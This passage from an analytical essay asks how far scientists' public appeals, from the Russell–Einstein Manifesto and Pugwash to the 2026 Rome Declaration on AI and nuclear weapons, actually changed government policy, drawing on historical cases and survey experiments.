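An appeal can have an effect in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence. It can change public opinion, give officials a new idea or a private channel to the other side, or lead its signatories to found a lasting organization. It can also strengthen a norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states should behave.

| Route | Good evidence of influence | How the evidence could mislead |
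|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Polls before and after, or an experiment in which only some people read the appeal | Other news changes opinion at the same time |
| Ideas and private channels | Minutes or memoirs in which an official credits a signatory | Officials may have had the idea already |
| A lasting body | Founders who carried out a plan set out in the appeal | Somebody else might have founded a similar body |
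| A norm | Governments that cite the appeal or feel they must justify ignoring it | The appeal may express a norm that already existed |

The 1955 appeals by Russell and the Mainau laureates may have strengthened the taboo on using atomic weapons, but they did not create it. The taboo already existed in March 1953, when President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a National Security Council meeting that it would have to be destroyed.

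More generally, the effect of an appeal is hard to isolate because the events that prompt people to write one also alarm governments. The Bikini accident of 1954 led Nehru to call within weeks for a halt to testing, and it also led Russell to write his manifesto. If a government later agrees to a treaty, it may be responding to the accident and not to the appeal. To tell which, historians would need to know what the government would have done without the appeal, and they have no way to observe that.

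A polite hearing is weak evidence of influence, as the pope's scientists found when they visited four governments in 1981. Written records of private talks are also scarce. Kraft and Sachse explain that Pugwash's leaders preferred to settle sensitive matters in person or by telephone, partly because they feared espionage, and that many government files on nuclear policy remain secret. They suggest focusing less on influence and treating Pugwash's survival as a sign that governments found it useful. But Pugwash could also have survived because its members valued it, so its survival is poor evidence that it affected policy.

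### How Pugwash worked

The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and it took Russell and his allies two years to hold one. They planned to meet in Delhi in December 1956 but cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, according to The Caravan's *Editor's Pick*. Russell then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman from the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, to pay for a meeting there. Twenty-two scientists came in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union by Kraft and Sachse's count. Ten years later, about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

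These meetings were much more private than a public appeal. A small committee chose whom to invite, and participants could not attribute remarks to each other afterwards. The organisers set aside private rooms for talks and arranged picnics and concerts where people could speak more freely. By the early 1960s, the committee had come to regard Russell, Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. They were three of the best-known public campaigners among scientists, and Russell had written the public manifesto with which the organisation began.

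The committee needed discretion because both blocs distrusted the meetings. Kraft and Sachse describe Western critics who thought the participants were naive or called them Communist stooges. American foundations were reluctant to give funds, but the American group refused Eaton's money because his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had become a liability. Communist governments chose delegates they considered reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards.

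Western governments became more interested in the meetings after the Moscow conference of 1960. People close to government, such as Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, began to attend, and officials in Washington and London came to see them as another way to talk to the Soviets.

Soviet scientists had less freedom than American ones to criticise their government, but they could more easily reach the few people who made its decisions. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". If Pugwash changed any government's policy, Moscow is therefore the most likely place to find the evidence.

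### The treaty on missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. It allowed each country two missile-defence sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. American scientists had argued for such limits since the early 1960s because they thought large defences would speed up the arms race and reward a first strike.

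Evangelista argued in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* that these scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues at Pugwash, who then persuaded Soviet leaders. Rani checked this argument step by step in a 2022 case study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The first step is well supported. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, a change that two Americans who knew him attributed to further informal meetings. Soviet scientists could have read the argument in American journals, where it concerned American interests, but at Pugwash people they had come to trust told them that limits would also serve the Soviet Union.

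The link from the scientists to Soviet leaders is harder to document. Soviet participants had personal connections to the government, and in 1967 its leaders noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference. Evangelista also thinks a KGB agent among the participants could have reported directly to the leadership. Surveillance meant to control the delegates may have helped to spread their ideas. But there is almost no record of a scientist making the case to a Soviet leader in person.

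Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, also credits the scientists with a major part in a "radical change" in Moscow's position, but he attributes much of their influence to a smaller body, a Soviet-American study group on arms control. Participants at the Moscow conference had proposed the group, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig considers the large conferences useful for opening a conversation but too unwieldy for detailed work. He thinks the scientists succeeded because they raised the subject at the right moment, built lasting networks and looked for shared interests.

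Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials. In June 1967 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it because he saw nothing wrong with weapons that saved lives. This supports Evangelista's case, since it shows that hearing the argument from a senior American official was not enough at the time.

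But other things changed between Glassboro and the treaty. The United States announced a missile defence of its own in September 1967, which gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for. Soviet builders also stopped work on half the launchers planned around Moscow, which suggests doubts about whether the system would work. If Soviet leaders thought missile defence was useless anyway, they had little to lose by giving it up and did not need the scientists' argument about stability to persuade them.

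Rani considers it about equally likely that all the Soviet technical advisers had lost faith in missile defence or that some were still optimistic. The scientists' argument would have been crucial only if some were still optimistic. If there was also, say, an 80% chance that the scientists' views reached the leaders and influenced them, the chance that Pugwash made the difference was about 40%. That is impressive for a series of conferences that cost very little compared with a missile, but Pugwash's decisive influence is much less certain than Kubbig's account suggests.

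The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty achieved less than the Pugwash scientists had hoped. Both superpowers kept adding warheads to their missiles throughout the 1970s, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The Chicago signatories repeated the Pugwash argument in 2025 when they asked China, Russia and the United States to forgo large missile defences. Because Pugwash is the most famous case of unofficial talks, it is better evidence of how much such talks can achieve than of what they usually achieve.

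### The 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all but underground nuclear tests. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth considers Pugwash a source of new ideas behind this treaty and the NPT of 1968. Paul Rubinson, who has studied the test ban in detail, emphasises that scientists played only a limited part in it.

The best-known Pugwash idea on nuclear testing was for the United States and the Soviet Union to place sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. American and Soviet scientists proposed it at the London conference in September 1962. These "black boxes" would help to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them, so the idea had reached the top of the Soviet government.

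Negotiators still failed to agree on a ban that covered underground tests. Khrushchev would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Americans wanted at least seven. Private conversations between Americans and Soviets had apparently misled him into believing that three would satisfy President Kennedy. The scientists' black boxes were a good way to verify an underground ban, but the two governments then settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests and so needed neither the boxes nor inspections.

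If Pauling's petition had any effect, it was through public opinion. He delivered it to the United Nations in January 1958. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests at the end of March, and all three nuclear powers stopped testing that November, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Eisenhower and Dulles worried that continued testing was damaging America's reputation abroad, but so many people were protesting that it is impossible to isolate Pauling's contribution. In April 1957, before he began collecting signatures, the Göttingen scientists published their manifesto, and then Albert Schweitzer, a peace laureate, broadcast a warning about fallout.

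The treaty also had reasons unrelated to fallout. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962, and over the following months Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, carried messages between them. Kennedy could also hope that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* concludes that scientists who had campaigned for a ban "could share in the treaty's success". This is reasonable because it leaves the size of that share open. The article also lists Einstein among the first signatories of Pauling's 1957 appeal, although he had died two years earlier.

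In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused. On 10 October 1963, the day the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that he had won the peace prize for 1962. The committee evidently thought his campaign had mattered, but it could not separate his influence from everyone else's any better than historians can.

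The treaty achieved much of what he had wanted on fallout, although France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. But governments have carried out more than twice as many nuclear tests since the treaty as before it, nearly all underground.

von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. He gave both treaties as examples. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* likewise describes Western scientists as politically weak compared with grass-roots movements. The test ban fits this view well. The missile-defence treaty fits it on the American side, where people living near the proposed missile sites protested in 1969 and the Senate came within one vote of rejecting the system. In Moscow there was no free public debate,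 and the scientists had to rely on access. An appeal meant to influence both kinds of government may therefore need public pressure in one and discreet contacts in the other, and Pugwash's quarrels with Russell and Pauling suggest that one organisation struggles to provide both.

### Two appeals in one week

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the first Mainau Declaration look like a natural experiment. Prominent scientists issued them within a week of each other in July 1955, both warned about the hydrogen bomb, and three people signed both. Only the manifesto led to a standing organisation, and only the manifesto asked scientists to hold a conference. The Mainau Declaration addressed its demand to "all nations" and set no further task for its signatories.

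It would be easy to conclude that an appeal lasts if it gives its own signatories a task. The two texts differed in too many other ways to establish this:

- Russell had Eric Burhop, Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat to help him organise a conference over the next two years.
- Eaton offered money and a place to meet.
- Frédéric Joliot-Curie's contacts helped to bring Soviet scientists, whereas Otto Hahn and Max Born had avoided known Communists.
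- The Mainau laureates already had a yearly meeting at Lindau and so had less need to create one.

It is also uncertain how far the manifesto was responsible for the conference that followed. The manifesto helped to bring it about, but Joliot-Curie had proposed an international conference before Russell drafted the text, and that proposal helped to produce the manifesto. East and West were starting to talk anyway. In August 1955, a month after the manifesto, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss peaceful uses of atomic energy. Without Russell, someone might have arranged a similar conference on weapons a few years later, perhaps under a government's control.

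The comparison supports the modest conclusion that famous names and a frightening subject are not enough to create a lasting body. The Mainau Declaration had both, and began with twice as many laureates as the manifesto, but it created no such body.

Even this contrast weakened over time. Hahn and Born later signed the Göttingen Manifesto, and in 1959 they and other signatories helped found the Federation of German Scientists, which became the West German branch of Pugwash.

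### What followed the Göttingen Manifesto

The eighteen West German scientists got a faster response than any other group of signatories. Five days after they published their manifesto, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer met five of them for most of a day. In a joint statement afterwards, he and the scientists said that West Germany did not make nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the scientists to help. In effect, Adenauer accepted their pledge not to build weapons without changing his policy.

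The Social Democrats opposed nuclear arms in the September 1957 election, but Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally won an absolute majority. In March 1958 parliament approved equipping the army with nuclear-capable weapons. More than 100,000 people protested in Hamburg the following month, but the government went ahead. West German forces received missiles and aircraft that could deliver nuclear warheads, while the United States kept control of the warheads.

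West Germany never acquired its own bomb, and it signed the NPT in 1969, which is close to what the eighteen had asked for. But the government had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and both superpowers wanted it to keep that promise. The manifesto may have made a German bomb harder to justify at home, but it did not stop the decision that had provoked it.

### Experiments on endorsements and expert messages

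Experiments avoid some of the difficulties historians face, because researchers can show a message to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another. Several of the best-known experiments test something similar to an appeal by Nobel laureates against nuclear war, though none tests such an appeal itself.

The least encouraging evidence concerns the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Floyd Zhang later told a random selection of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement. Among Donald Trump's supporters, learning of it greatly reduced trust in the journal and somewhat reduced trust in scientists generally. When Zhang offered participants *Nature* articles about vaccines, Trump supporters who knew of the endorsement requested them more than a third less often. Biden supporters hardly changed their view of the journal, and there was little sign that the endorsement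 changed anyone's mind about the candidates.

An appeal against nuclear war does not endorse a candidate, so it may provoke less hostility than an endorsement would. The risk of hostility would grow if people came to associate a demand with one party, which seems more likely for limits on AI companies than for crisis hotlines.

Doctors in the Czech Republic had more success. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 of them during the pandemic and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. Most of the public thought the figure was much lower, and the most common guess was 50%. In a sample of 2,101 people, those who learned the true figure were about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference lasted nine months. Nearly all the relevant specialists agreed on this question, which was within their competence, whereas the Rome signatories had no such consensus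 to report on deterrence or the speed of AI development.

Information about nuclear war can also change attitudes. In 2023 Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States about a fictional nuclear attack, after showing some of them graphics about nuclear winter. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among the Americans who saw the graphics and 13% lower among the British who did. Participants answered minutes after seeing them, so the effect could have faded within days.

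In two experiments, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons surveyed 1,219 Americans and 1,333 Japanese to test how arguments against the nuclear ban treaty affect support for it. Without counterarguments, about 65% of the Americans and 75% of the Japanese wanted their country to join, which neither has done. Support fell in both countries when participants read official objections or learned that other people opposed the treaty, although a majority of the Japanese still wanted to join.

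Public support is thus already high in both countries, and an appeal that raised it by a few points would probably change little. Few people base their vote on nuclear policy. Laureates might achieve more by making existing supporters care enough to put pressure on their representatives. None of these experiments measured that effect.

### Rome after five months

Pugwash, one of the organising partners, says the assembly is meant to address the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons and to "create public awareness and momentum" for reducing them. The second aim can be compared with what has happened since 16 July 2026.

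By early December, no nuclear-armed government appeared to have replied publicly to the declaration, and none had announced a policy that it attributed to the text. Clarke's September account, which draws on reporting from Rome, mentions no official reaction. The organisers and participants recognised that their call needed urgent follow-up.

**The United Nations.** The signatories endorsed the UN's scientific panel on AI, but there is no sign that the panel or the General Assembly has used their declaration. Members of the TPNW were due to hold their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December. The conference would have been a natural place to cite the declaration, which praises the treaty, but it is not yet clear whether any delegation did.

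The organisers do not seem to have announced a follow-up to the assembly. Two gatherings in two years, in Chicago and Rome, could be the start of a series, but so far each has had its own host and list of demands.

Coverage of the Rome Declaration came mostly from Catholic media, arms control specialists and the participants' own organisations. *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reported the signing in Angelus News the same day, and Aleteia published a selection of quotations five days later. The Elders reprinted the text, and so did British Pugwash, as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026). Most people who read this coverage probably already sympathised with the declaration's aims. The press reports give no total for signatures from the public, which would be the simplest measure of popular support.

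IPS (2026) told its readers that the declaration "states that artificial intelligence cannot be left solely to military or commercial interests", but the adopted text contains no such statement. The signatories may well agree with the idea, which resembles passages in the pope's encyclical.

Little criticism of the declaration has appeared in print. In his commentary for the European Leadership Network, Nikita Gryazin welcomed it as a source of political momentum but noted that the Chicago text had been more specific about human control and decision time. Religion Watch left open whether the declaration would shape policy or "remains aspirational", and was more confident that it would help define Leo XIV's papacy. Nobody prominent in government or the AI industry seems to have attacked it. This probably reflects a lack of attention more than agreement, since the declaration calls for slower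 AI development and the elimination of nuclear weapons.

Several events in the five months after the declaration resemble something in it, but none of the people involved is on record as crediting it. AI employees asked for tools to pace development, leading companies discussed limits on their models, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Each step has a more obvious origin. The companies were reacting to their own models' progress, and the United States and China had already agreed on human control over nuclear weapons in 2024.

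The silence is only weak evidence of failure. In December 1955, five months after Russell's press conference, the Pugwash organisation did not yet exist, and the first treaty that historians connect with it was nearly eight years away. An observer then would have had little reason to expect more from the manifesto than from the Mainau Declaration.

Russell's resolution, however, specified what scientists should do next, and several of his allies were already working on it. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly asks for "expanded research and dialogue" on new international institutions for AI but assigns nobody to organise it. By Kubbig's standards, the assembly raised an important subject at a good moment but still has to build a lasting network. Pugwash sent at least eight people to Castel Gandolfo and already has contacts in many countries, so it could host a small, private group of American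 and Chinese specialists like the one Doty once ran with Soviet colleagues. Neither Pugwash nor the other organisers have announced such a group.
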